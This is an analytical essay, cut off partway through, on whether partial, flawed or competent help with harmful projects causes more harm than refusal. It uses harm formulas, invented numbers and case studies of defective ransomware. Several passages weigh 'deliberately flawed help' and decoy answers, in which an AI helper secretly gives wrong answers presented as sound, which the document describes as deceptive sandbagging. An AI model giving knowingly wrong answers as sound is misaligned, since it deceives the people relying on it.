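# Partial Assistance and the Extra Harm Caused by Incompetent Misuse

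## What the question is and how the three policies compare

VECT is ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. It destroyed nearly all the valuable files its makers meant to sell back, and according to Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026), even the makers could not restore them.

People with harmful projects often do not fully understand what they are doing, and many get help from a manual, a forum, a rented tool, a better-trained friend or, in recent years, a chatbot. Sometimes the help is good enough for them to go ahead but too poor for them to do the job well. Does the bungled result hurt more people than a refusal would have? Does it hurt more people than competent help would have? Answering yes to one question does not settle the other.

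AI developers face both at scale, because training a model to answer a kind of request in a certain way affects everyone who sends it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. Under this document, Claude should imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, each with their own motives, and look for the best response to the whole group, so that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one asker in a million could use the answer to hurt others. Claude can carry out other tasks even if most askers mean ill, because they could do little harm with the result or because the remaining askers gain a great deal.

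### Kinds of help, kinds of outcome

A helper who refuses tells the asker so. Partial help openly leaves out some of what was asked, though what it includes may be correct. Flawed help contains errors the helper did not intend. In deliberately flawed help, the helper makes the answer wrong on purpose and presents it as sound. One example is a decoy answer, which looks like working instructions but isn't. Competent help is what a capable and willing expert would give.

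Flawed help can cause harm even without a bad motive on either side. AlgorithmWatch's *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* quotes Alexey Lavrov, a Munich computer repairer who has seen several cases in which a chatbot encouraged people to rescue a damaged hard drive themselves, using steps that can worsen the damage. Without the advice, they might have brought him the drive in better condition. Repair shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt told the same reporter that they had seen no such cases, so the article shows that this kind of harm can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

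Partial help and deliberately flawed help can look alike because both give the person asking less than the helper could, but only partial help discloses that something is missing. Anthropic wants Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. It rules out "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that nothing better is available. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but the person still learns that the answer is incomplete and can stop, look elsewhere or guess. If they guess wrong, partial help can lead to the same kind of accident as flawed help, even if everything Claude said was correct.

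A project works if it does what its author wanted. A project that doesn't is a harmful failure if it still injures someone or destroys something, and a harmless failure otherwise. The same ruined files therefore count as a failure for an extortionist, who needs something to sell back, and as a success for a saboteur.

Experiments on AI help can easily miss the difference between harmful and harmless failure. If an experiment records only pass or fail, a novice who gave up counts the same as one who hurt somebody. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), on how to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, argues for several measurements at key points along the way instead of a single pass-or-fail result. It adds that knowing how AI changes novices' reactions to their own errors could suggest new ways to reduce risk.

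### Who gets hurt

A project can harm its author, the intended target, or bystanders. Collateral harm includes harm to people the author did not mean to hurt and harm of a kind the author did not intend, so the target can suffer it too. The attackers who used VECT meant to disrupt a target company's business and take its money, not to destroy its records, so the permanent loss of those records was collateral harm.

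Extra harm is harm from a bungled project that a working version would not have caused. It is only part of the story, because failure usually spares people something as well. For a single project:

harm if it fails = harm if it works − harm the failure spares people + extra harm

So a failed attempt is worse than a successful one only when the extra harm it causes exceeds the harm it spares. Faulty ransomware that permanently destroys files spares its victims little, because their work is interrupted anyway and they may pay the ransom before learning that the files can't be recovered. If a would-be poisoner makes only himself ill, the intended victim is unharmed, and few people would call that worse than a successful poisoning.

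The poisoner example raises the question of whether an author's own injuries should count toward the total harm. One reason to exclude them is that he chose the risk. Anthropic lists consent among the considerations that affect how much weight a potential harm deserves, and gives the example of information that could harm only the person asking for it. But some authors are teenagers or people in a crisis, and an author's injury also burdens other people. Neither including nor excluding these injuries is neutral, and the choice can reverse a verdict.

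### The comparison as a formula

Take everyone who sends a given request, and suppose that the helper answers all of them under policy p. Let w_p be the number of projects that then work and m_p the number that fail harmfully. Let W be the average harm of a working project and M the average harm of a harmful failure. Total harm under the policy is

w_p × W + m_p × M

Harmless failures add nothing to the sum. The letter r stands for refusal, f for flawed help and c for competent help. Partial help and deliberately flawed help fit the same formula, each with its own values.

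Flawed help does more harm than competent help when

w_f × W + m_f × M > w_c × W + m_c × M

Collecting the terms gives (m_f − m_c) × M > (w_c − w_f) × W. Provided that flawed help causes more harmful failures than competent help does, both sides can be divided by (m_f − m_c) and by W:

M/W > (w_c − w_f) / (m_f − m_c)

The right-hand side is the number of working projects that competent help adds for each harmful failure it removes. If competent help only turned would-be accidents into successes, the ratio would be 1, and flawed help would be the worse policy whenever the average accident did more damage than the average success. But competent help also rescues some projects that would otherwise have come to nothing, and each of these raises the ratio. Much of the disagreement over flawed and competent help should therefore be about people who currently get nowhere but would do harm with better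 advice. Competent help might also draw in so many more serious attempts that accidents rise along with successes, in which case no value of M makes flawed help the worse policy.

The comparison with refusal runs differently. Flawed help does more harm than refusal when

(m_f − m_r) × M > (w_r − w_f) × W

Flawed help usually leaves at least as many working projects as refusal does, because some askers spot and correct the errors. The right-hand side is then zero or negative, so any rise in harmful failures makes flawed help worse than refusal, however mild the failures are. Flawed help can be better than refusal only if it diverts enough people from projects that would have worked. For example, someone who would have found good instructions elsewhere after a refusal might instead trust the bad ones and fail. Decoy answers are meant to work this way, but they require askers who could succeed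 on their own and would still trust the decoy.

Risk models for AI misuse tend to include only the first half of the formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack. Together these give an expected annual loss, which is w × W in the notation above, with w split into its parts. The model has no separate term for damage from failed attempts. An analyst could count a botched attack as a success with unusually high damage, but because better help raises the chance of success in the model, it would then seem to make botched attacks more common.

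Uplift usually means how much help raises a person's chance of success. Murray and colleagues use the word more broadly, and the three kinds they distinguish are still useful for seeing how help changes the numbers. Efficacy uplift raises an attack's chance of success, so it moves projects out of both kinds of failure and into w. Volume uplift increases the number of attacks, which raises both w and m. Target uplift lets attackers reach larger and better-defended victims, which raises W, and also M if the bungled attacks reach the same victims. Flawed help could plausibly provide a lot of volume uplift and very little efficacy uplift.

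Putting real values on m and M would be hard because both are quantities, not probabilities. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one scenario, the answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than for probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

### An example with invented numbers

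The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with a harmful project, and a project that works causes 10 units of harm on average (W = 10).

| Policy | Projects that work | Harmful failures | Come to nothing | Total harm if M = 10 | Total harm if M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 10 | 980 | 200 | 600 |
| Flawed help | 30 | 120 | 850 | 1,500 | 6,300 |
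| Competent help | 320 | 20 | 660 | 3,400 | 4,200 |

When an accident is about as bad as a success (M = 10), competent help does by far the most harm because many more projects succeed. When an accident is five times as bad as a success, flawed help does more harm than competent help. The two policies do equal harm, 3,780 units each, when M/W equals (320 − 30) / (120 − 20), or 2.9, so M is 29.

The crossover is so high because competent help adds 290 working projects but removes only 100 harmful failures. The extra 190 projects come from people who would have got nowhere with flawed help. Without those 190, competent help would leave 130 working projects, and the crossover would drop to M = 10.

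Refusal does the least harm at any positive value of M, including the two used here, because it leaves the fewest working projects and the fewest accidents. Even if flawed help is worse than competent help, both do more harm than refusal. Diversion would not change this result for flawed help. Even if diversion stopped all ten of the projects that work after a refusal, flawed help would prevent 100 units of harm but cause 110 more accidents than refusal. It could do less harm overall only if those accidents averaged less than one unit each.

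The answer changes when the askers are more capable. In another invented example, 100 people succeed by other means after a refusal and 10 fail harmfully, while flawed help leads to 20 successes and 60 harmful failures. Flawed help then does less harm than refusal if M is below 16.

Whether authors' own injuries are counted can also reverse the ranking. Suppose 30 of the 50 units in the M = 50 table fall on the authors themselves, and successful projects leave their authors unhurt. Excluding authors' injuries then lowers M to 20, at which flawed help totals 2,700 and competent help 3,600.

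Because M is an average, it can be 50 even if accidents of that size are rare. If 119 of the 120 failures under flawed help each did one unit of harm and the other did 5,881, M would be 50. An estimate based on a handful of ordinary accidents would then be far too low, while one based on a single famous disaster could be too high.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The risk that help adds to what would have existed anyway is called counterfactual or marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to AI models that anyone can download, considering how much risk they add relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. Its framework calls for analysts to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions.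 Six of the seven misuse studies assessed in the paper had incomplete analyses by this standard.

Whether flawed help increases or reduces harm depends on the baseline. In the invented example with M at 10, flawed help causes 1,300 more units of harm than refusal and 1,900 fewer than competent help. A developer defending a leaky safeguard would naturally prefer the comparison with competent help.

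Companies do not agree on a baseline for measuring marginal risk. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls marginal risk a sensible approach in general but notes that some companies now measure it against their competitors' models. These companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The paper also lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

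When the baseline moves, risk can climb even though each step looks small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds a similar problem in safety frameworks that assess what a new model "uniquely" enables, since they don't count capabilities that other models already have. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more bluntly that the concept has become a way to justify unacceptable risk-taking. Simple arithmetic partly supports this objection. If three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, removing one would lower the overall chance only from 99.2 to 96 percent, and each could truthfully describe its marginal contribution as small.

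The same thing can happen with bungled projects. Suppose that everyone one company refuses goes to a rival that gives flawed help. With M at 50, total harm is 6,300 whether the company refuses or gives flawed help itself, so the marginal harm of its own flawed help is zero. The rival can reason in the same way. Marginal risk is the right tool for comparing policies, and the comparisons here depend on it, but it can be zero even when total harm is large.

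Measures of uplift can also miss the harm caused by failed projects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that in AI safety research, "uplift" means an increase in human capability resulting from AI access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents a user's capability with assistance as a function of the user's unaided capability, the AI system's capability and the outside access available to the assisted process. It explicitly does not assume that assistance always improves performance, but it still measures capability rather than harm. Suppose assistance leaves the number of working projects at 10 but raises the number of harmful failures from 10 to 60. A study that counted only successes would report no uplift, even though people had suffered 50 more accidents.

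### What the formula has no term for

The formula assumes that everyone asks once, tries once and stops, but people who fail may try again. If half of the 120 people who failed harmfully after flawed help tried again and failed in the same way, flawed help would do another 3,000 units of harm at M = 50. Some would learn from the first failure and succeed the next time, which would add to w instead. In both cases, the formula understates the harm from flawed help.

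Failure can also get people caught, because a fire, a hospital visit or a furious victim can bring in the police, while someone whose project works may stay hidden and do it again. Suppose that the police stop everyone who fails harmfully and that everyone who succeeds repeats the project twice. At M = 50, total harm is then 6,900 with flawed help and 10,600 with competent help, so competent help is again worse. This result depends heavily on how many failures lead to an arrest, which will vary a lot between cases such as a kitchen explosion and an anonymous attack from another country.

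Refused users can go elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that guardrails at the large AI companies will fail in the long term because people will share smaller open models that have none. The essay says such models already match the best commercial ones. Even if they trail by some months, they matter here because the 10 successes and 10 accidents after a refusal depend on what other help is available. If half of the refused users found flawed help of the same quality somewhere else, refusal at M = 50 would do 3,450 units of harm instead of 600. If more than about 63 percent did, refusal would do more harm than competent help. At M = 10, it would not do so at any share. The argument that "they could get it anywhere" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it counts against refusal only if people do go elsewhere, the help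 they find there is bad, and accidents are much worse than successes.

The formula also holds W and M fixed across policies, which favors competent help, since better advice may lead people to attempt bigger projects. If each working project under competent help did 20 units of harm instead of 10, that policy's total at M = 50 would be 7,400, above the 6,300 for flawed help.

Finally, the sum counts only harm. Many requests are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so refusing them also denies help to people with legitimate purposes. Partly for this reason, Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. A full comparison would subtract the benefits to these people from each policy's total, which would usually lower the total for competent help the most.

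### Has anyone argued for this?

The claim that flawed help with harmful projects can do more damage than competent help has no settled name, and no author seems to have defended it directly, though several come close.

Schneier on Security describes people who have "ability but no skill". Computers, and now AI, let them do things that once took years of training. According to the essay, that training also gave doctors and engineers an ethical code. But the worry is that the unskilled people will succeed, which is an argument about w and points towards giving less help.

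*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) comes closer to arguing that competent help reduces harm. It notes that cyberattacks have uncertain effects and may hit unintended targets or provoke escalation. AI trained on limited data, or only on data from the aggressor's culture, may advise an attacker poorly about how people will respond, whereas appropriately trained AI might identify a victim's red lines that human aggressors would have missed. Better advice could therefore mean less collateral harm. The paper does not ask whether this reduction would outweigh the harm from attacks that better advice makes possible, and without that comparison there is no case that competent help reduces harm overall.

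Accidents can pose more risk than intended use. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes more than 80 percent of the risk from state biological weapons programmes to unauthorised or accidental release. But those programmes employ trained scientists, and nobody in the example is giving or refusing help. The share is high because states are unlikely to use such a weapon deliberately, while their programmes have had many accidents. In the formula, this means w is very small, so the share can be high even if an accident is no worse than an attack.

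The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, offers an older, opposing view. Its entry on *script kiddies* describes people who cause mischief with attack programs that others wrote, often without understanding them. It says the adverse impact is "usually minimal" because the security community already knows most of the tools. That reason depends on existing defences, so it would not apply to a novel program that an AI system wrote for one user, or to an accident in somebody's kitchen. The entry is still worth taking seriously as a reminder that incompetence may normally lead to harmless failure.

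The gap in the literature may exist partly because of how researchers divide up the subject. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, where a person means to do harm, from mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it. It then sets mistakes aside, on the grounds that severe harm from them seems much less likely and that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also prevent accidents. The second reason holds for a safeguard that stops a project altogether, but not obviously for one that lets the project go ahead with worse advice. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), on tracing AI agents to the people who run them, assigns unintentional harm to benign operators and deliberate harm to malicious ones, which leaves no obvious place for a malicious operator who hurts the wrong people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* allows that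 foreseeable misuse could lead to "intended or unintended harms", but adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

Incident records are no easier to use. Under the coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders classify misuse based on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked", so a bungled attack and a successful one can receive the same code. A separate field records where the harm first arose, and one of its values covers errors in the system's own outputs. Combining the two fields would identify some cases in which a misuser received bad help, but not whether the project then did what the misuser wanted. The rules also warn against copying the databases' own purpose fields, because in misuse cases these often record the misuser's aim. A researcher would need that aim to tell harmful failures from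 successes.

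## Ransomware that cannot give the data back

Incident records rarely show what a misuser wanted, but ransomware gangs state it in a note that demands money and promises to restore the files in return. If nobody can restore them, the gang cannot keep its promise, and it may not learn this until after a victim has paid.

It is simpler to treat every attack with ransomware that cannot restore files as bungled, whether or not the victim pays, and to ask how much worse off the victims are than if the program had worked. Strictly speaking, a gang that gets paid has succeeded, and the ruined files are collateral harm from that success, but counting attacks that way would hide the cases that matter most here.

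### Why extortion needs reversible encryption

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims, writes in its analysis *Obscura Ransomware* (2025) that ransomware normally creates a new key for each file, locks that key so that only the attackers can open it, and stores the locked copy with the file. Victims who pay get a decryptor, a program that uses the attackers' secret to restore the files. Check Point's *VECT Ransomware*, a guide for companies, treats this exchange of payment for decryption as the gangs' whole business model.

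So a secret has to survive the attack, and only the attackers can have it. A programming error can break either condition. If the malware loses the secret, victims can't recover their files even if they pay, and the ransomware has become a wiper, malware that permanently destroys data. If the malware leaves the secret where victims can find it or work it out, they can restore their files without paying.

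Standard terminology does little to distinguish extortion from destruction. In MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, the entry *Data Encrypted for Impact* covers both encryption for ransom and permanent loss "where the key is not saved or transmitted". An incident report that cites only this entry doesn't show which of the two happened.

### Four strains that lose the data

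VECT is the best documented case. Its makers supply it to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep most of the ransom. The makers are therefore the helpers, and the affiliates are the people who ask for help and receive flawed help.

Check Point Research obtained the VECT ransomware through a forum account and published its analysis in April 2026. The program discards information that anyone would need to restore a file larger than 128 KB. Many office documents and nearly all databases and backups exceed that size. The versions for Windows, Linux and ESXi (software that runs many virtual servers on one machine) all have the defect, and so does a sample from before the release of VECT 2.0 in February 2026.

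Check Point Research found that VECT scrambles only parts of a large file and leaves the rest unchanged. In a very large file, the lost parts may be a tiny fraction of the whole, though a database may still not open without them. Some accounts overstate the loss, including SOCRadar's *Dark Web Profile* (2026), which puts it at three quarters of every large file.

VECT is unusual in how many people could use it. Affiliates at first paid a $250 entry fee, which the gang waived for applicants from Russia and other former Soviet states. In April 2026, an administrator of the crime forum BreachForums began sending a personal access key to every registered member, with no test of skill or reputation. SOCRadar puts the number of accounts at 323,986. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* expects that far fewer members would launch attacks, which is surely right. Still, one attack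 for every 1,000 accounts would mean about 324 attacks. This is the volume uplift described earlier with hardly any efficacy uplift, because many more people can attack but the tool they get is bad at extortion.

The affiliates had other reasons to complain. The security company JUMPSEC ran the program and found that the ransom note's link to a negotiation page led to an error. The only other contact was an address that affiliates could not change. JUMPSEC suspects VECT's makers may have meant to let affiliates do the work and then cut them out of the deal. If so, they deliberately gave affiliates flawed help. The encryption defect looks more like a mistake, and Check Point thinks the gang's operators may not know about it.

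Nobody has a good count of the organisations that lost data to VECT. In April, Check Point Research saw two victims on the leak site where the gang threatens to publish stolen files. SOCRadar counted 25 published victims within four months of the gang's debut, 16 percent of them in healthcare. The two counts cover almost the same period, so they cannot both be complete. Sophos reports that the gang boasted of 154 attacks and "tens of successful payments" within two months.

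None of these figures measures destroyed files. A gang can list a company after stealing its data without encrypting anything, and SOCRadar describes two of the April listings as unverified. Access to those companies came from TeamPCP, a gang that tampered with popular software packages to harvest login details. TeamPCP says it never used VECT's program and always used its own. Sophos reports at least one verified VECT deployment that used login details from TeamPCP, so the number of deployments is at least one and, by the gang's own count, at most 154.

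Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) describes a defect that affects only the gang's program for ESXi servers. The program locks files with a damaged key that has no matching secret key, so even the gang cannot unlock them. Nitrogen's makers built on leaked code from Conti, an older ransomware group, but introduced this mistake themselves. In May 2026, three months after Coveware's analysis, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn acknowledged an attack by the gang. According to Rescana's *Nitrogen Ransomware Attack on Foxconn* (2026), the attack shut down timecard systems and suspended normal production. This shows that the gang was still active, but not that the faulty program destroyed any of Foxconn's files.

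Sicarii, which appeared in December 2025, creates new keys each time it runs and then discards the one needed for recovery. According to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*, researchers at the security company Halcyon found the defect and suspect with moderate confidence that AI tools contributed to it. Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) found only one published victim, a manufacturer in Greece. In private messages, the gang's spokesman claimed three to six victims in about a month and said all of them had paid, but he then dismissed the Greek company as "just a test".

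In the same analysis, Check Point Research credited Sicarii with "credible ransomware functionality" and did not report the missing key. Its samples may have come from a different version, or the defect may have been easy to miss. Either way, a company in the middle of an attack is unlikely to find a defect that specialists did not report.

Sicarii is also a less clear example of extra harm than VECT, because some of its destruction is intentional. It installs a separate component that damages start-up files and wipes disks to slow recovery. A version with sound encryption would do this too, so the extra harm is limited to files that the victim could otherwise have recovered by paying the ransom.

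Obscura fails only on files larger than 1 GB, for which it never stores the key. Its victims can recover smaller files if they pay, but the largest files are often the most important. WatchGuard's *Obscura* lists seven known victims, including organisations in German utilities and Danish media.

VECT, Sicarii and Obscura have a few dozen published victims between them at most, and some of those victims may have had backups. These cases are evidence that badly made ransomware can destroy the data it was meant to hold for ransom, but not that this happens often or accounts for much of the total damage from ransomware.

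### Errors that spare the victims

The same incompetence can also help victims, sometimes within one program. JUMPSEC tested VECT on four files. It fully encrypted the 18 KB file and renamed the 64 KB file but left its contents untouched. Only the 256 KB and 1 MB files suffered permanent loss. Check Point Research differs on the middle sizes, reporting that VECT encrypts everything up to 128 KB in a form that the gang could reverse. In both accounts, victims fare better with small files than with large ones.

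VECT is also slow. It took several minutes to process 18,000 files in JUMPSEC's test, while LockBit, an established competitor, processes about 25,000 a minute. Check Point Research found that VECT's Windows version contains routines for hiding from analysts but never runs them. A slower and more visible attack gives defenders more time to interrupt it. In the single-project formula, VECT's errors therefore increase both the extra harm and the harm that failure spares people, but a list of its ruined databases shows only the extra harm.

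Other strains have had flaws that let victims recover their data without paying. In an earlier campaign against ESXi servers, a flaw let owners restore their files with a free tool. The attackers soon changed their program, and the tool stopped working on newly encrypted servers, as TechRadar's *It might be impossible now to recover data from VMware ransomware attacks* reported. Halcyon (2026) noted that Crytox, another strain, has a weak source of randomness, which can make keys easier to guess. Halcyon also says its analysis of Crytox attacks helped victims recover critical data, though the recovery may not have depended on this weakness.

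Gangs have more reason to fix errors that let victims recover for free than errors that destroy files. Free recovery costs a gang money at once, and the gang will notice when people stop negotiating. Destroying files costs it nothing until victims learn of the error, and by then some may have paid. The ESXi campaign and VECT fit this pattern. The makers of the ESXi program repaired it quickly, but VECT's makers denied on X that there was a problem after JUMPSEC published its findings. At the end of April, Check Point Research reported that no known version of VECT had been corrected. Morphisec's *VECT: Ransomware That Can't Decrypt* (2026), from June, describes further damage in a VECT 2.0 sample that the gang's own decryptor could not reliably reverse.

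Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and gangs also correct destructive errors. But if the pattern holds, mistakes that help victims will tend to disappear while those that hurt them remain. The programs in circulation would then do more extra harm than a random sample of beginners' mistakes would.

### How much worse than working ransomware?

VECT's victims are best compared with victims of working ransomware, who often don't get all their files back. Some refuse to pay, some pay and recover only part of their data, and nearly all lose time.

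Good figures on how often victims recover their data are hard to find. Coveware says that a quick search turns up a dozen contradictory statistics, that results vary widely from case to case, and that broad averages are useless to a company deciding whether to pay. In its experience, data loss usually comes from badly written ransomware, and it rejects the common explanation that gangs take the money and keep the key. Coveware has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a tool that checks whether encrypted files are recoverable, but it sees many more cases than an outsider does.

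If Coveware is right, ransomware can fall anywhere between "working" and "broken". Obscura's decryption works for a company whose largest file is half a gigabyte but fails for one with a big database. Many strains with a good reputation for restoring data probably ruin some files for some victims.

Indirect evidence suggests that paying often works. Arghire (2026), in *Fake Decryption Tools Masked $11M Markup in Ransomware Recovery Scheme*, reports charges that Zohar Pinhasi of the recovery company MonsterCloud bought decryption keys from gangs and billed clients much more for what looked like the company's own recovery work. The alleged scheme could hardly have lasted if the keys had usually failed.

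Even without a reliable recovery rate, it is possible to see what the answer depends on. Take only victims with no usable backup. Let D be what it costs a victim never to get the files back, R the ransom, q the share of victims who pay, and s the share of D that a payer avoids when the ransomware works. Leaving aside the cost of the interruption, the average loss with working ransomware is

D − q × s × D + q × R

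With broken ransomware, if the same victims pay because they know no better, the average loss is D + q × R. The difference between the two is

extra harm per victim = q × s × D

The extra harm therefore falls entirely on people who would have paid and got data back. Victims who would never have paid, or who can restore everything from backups, lose nothing more because of the defect. If victims know about the defect and keep their money, their average loss is D, and the extra harm shrinks to q × (s × D − R).

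To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose ransomware hits 100 organisations and the interruption costs each of them $500,000. Sixty restore everything from backups. The other 40 would each lose $1 million if they never got their files back, and 20 of those 40 would each pay a ransom of $200,000.

| Share of the loss that payers avoid if the ransomware works | Total cost, working | Total cost, broken, 20 pay anyway | Total cost, broken, nobody pays |
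|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $74 million | $94 million | $90 million |
| 80 percent | $78 million | $94 million | $90 million |
| 40 percent | $86 million | $94 million | $90 million |

Broken ransomware does more harm in every row, but not by a large factor. If payers avoid 80 percent of their loss when the ransomware works, the broken version does about 1.2 times as much harm. If they avoid 40 percent, the factor is below 1.1. The factor shrinks as ordinary ransomware becomes less reliable because the defect then prevents less recovery.

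More valuable files would raise the factor, but not above about 1.67 if half of the victims without backups pay and payers avoid 80 percent of their loss. Under those assumptions, 60 percent of the possible loss happens even when the ransomware works. In the first invented example, a bungled project had to do 2.9 times as much harm as a working one before competent help became the less harmful policy. Ransomware could reach that factor only if payers avoided about two thirds of all the losses of victims without backups, which would require both widespread payment and very good decryptors.

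These numbers leave out some of the harm a broken strain causes. A victim who spends a week negotiating for files the attacker cannot restore starts rebuilding a week late. Halcyon's researchers therefore advise companies hit by Sicarii to skip negotiations and find other ways to recover. The averages also hide the worst cases, such as a hospital that permanently loses patient records and may suffer harm that no ransom figure reflects.

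The threshold of 2.9 may be too high for ransomware, though, because a repaired VECT would mostly hit the same victims as the broken one. If the number of attacks stayed the same, any factor above 1 would make the broken version worse.

The number of attacks would probably not stay the same, which explains why two companies that studied VECT seem to disagree. JUMPSEC concludes that "Vect's incompetence makes it more dangerous", because working ransomware at least gives victims a chance to pay for the return of their data. Check Point warns that a corrected version, spread through the same network of affiliates, "would be significantly more dangerous". Both can be right, because JUMPSEC is considering a single victim while Check Point is considering the whole operation. JUMPSEC itself says the gang's partners would be a formidable combination if they had even a mildly competent program.

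With a factor of 1.2, repairing the program increases total harm if it raises the number of attacks by more than about a fifth, so even modest growth would make Check Point's concern matter more. VECT promises affiliates at least 80 percent of each ransom, an offer that is much more attractive if the decryptor works than if victims know that payment is pointless. Given several hundred thousand potential affiliates, growth of more than a fifth seems likely. For VECT at least, the defect probably makes each attack worse for its victims but protects other people by limiting the number of attacks.

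### Do victims stop paying?

One could also argue that unrecoverable ransomware reduces harm in the long term. Every victim who pays and gets nothing back gives the next one a reason to refuse. If enough victims refuse, extortion becomes less profitable and fewer criminals attempt it, so the losses of today's victims prevent more people from being harmed later.

Distrust could offset the extra cost without preventing an enormous number of later attacks. In the 80 percent row of the table, 100 attacks with the broken program cost $16 million more than 100 with a working one. An average attack with a working program costs $780,000, so distrust would have to prevent about 21 later attacks, or roughly one for every five attacks with the broken program.

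But distrust works this way only if victims know which ransomware is broken, and the usual test is a poor way to find out. Before paying, a victim commonly sends the gang a sample file to check that the gang can decrypt it. Broken ransomware can pass this test, and the victim then discovers the defect only after paying. VECT's ransom note offers to restore up to four small files, and small files are the only kind VECT can restore. A company hit by Obscura will see the test succeed unless it sends a file larger than 1 GB.

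Knowing the name of the strain does not always help. Nitrogen's defect affects only one of its programs, so Coveware tells victims to examine the malware that encrypted their servers. Names are also easy to copy. VECT's program displays the name of another ransomware operation, DEVMAN, and JUMPSEC warns that anyone could have planted it there.

When victims cannot tell strains apart, distrust also hurts some of them. In the example, a victim that refuses to pay because it wrongly assumes a working decryptor is broken saves $200,000 but loses files it values at $800,000. The refusal may still be good for society because it denies a gang its income, but the victim bears the whole cost.

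The limited evidence on payments to these gangs does not suggest that victims have realized the gangs cannot restore their data. VECT claims dozens of payments, and Sicarii's spokesman claimed that every victim had paid. These claims are weak evidence because both gangs were advertising for affiliates and had reason to exaggerate. The gangs also made them before most of the warnings came out.

Secrecy makes it harder for victims to learn from one another. If the charges that Arghire describes are true, MonsterCloud's clients funded ransomware gangs while believing they had avoided paying them. Such clients cannot tell others whether payment worked, because they don't know that anyone paid. Coveware notes that many other victims hesitate to admit they were attacked at all.

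Broken encryption weakens a gang's offer to restore files for a ransom, but the gang can still threaten to publish stolen data. VECT's ransom note includes this threat, and Sicarii copies files and passwords before it encrypts anything. A company may pay to keep its customers' records off the internet even if it knows that its own copies are gone.

Criminals who stop trusting one program can also switch to another. When VECT's defect became public, TeamPCP continued its extortion and announced that it had been using its own encryption program all along. A program's bad reputation may therefore lead attackers to use better tools, which would improve later victims' chances of getting their files back without making attacks less likely.

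It is easier to defend the narrower argument that public warnings about a named strain can stop payments to that gang, whatever happens to extortion in general. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon told victims, "Don't pay a Sicarii ransom", because they would get nothing useful in return. In the example, a warning that reached everyone would save the 20 payers $4 million, a quarter of the extra harm caused by the defect. The other $12 million in harm would remain because the files would still be lost.

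Testing whether the broader effect exists would require payment rates for many strains before and after their defects became known, and a way to separate payments for decryption from payments to stop stolen data being leaked. Gangs and victims both have reasons to keep such figures to themselves. Until someone collects them, the benefits to future victims are speculative and should not be used to excuse the certain losses of present ones.

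Public warnings can also help the gangs. In the article describing Obscura's defect, Coveware acknowledged that attackers study technical write-ups and update their programs when someone exposes a bug. A warning can save current victims from buying a useless decryptor, but it can also prompt the gang to produce one that works, which would give later victims a reason to pay.

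## Malware that spreads or breaks more than its author planned

VECT and similar programs ruin the files of companies the attackers chose. Other malware goes wrong in where it spreads, how fast it multiplies or when it stops, and then it may hurt people its author had never heard of. Judging whether the error made things worse requires finding out what the author wanted, what happened instead and who got hurt, then estimating what a working version would have done. The estimate involves guesswork, but comparing flawed help with competent help depends on it.

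### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show how poor security was on the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he designed the worm to use little computing time and escape notice. He also limited how often it would copy itself onto a computer that already had it, since many copies would slow the machine until it crashed. But he underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computers again. Copies piled up, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze.

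Morris and a friend at Harvard tried to undo the damage by sending out an anonymous message telling programmers how to kill the worm, but the message got through too late because the worm had clogged the network. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the US Congress's auditors, reports that many sites disconnected from the Internet to protect themselves, which made it harder for them to learn about repairs. Even so, university experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days.

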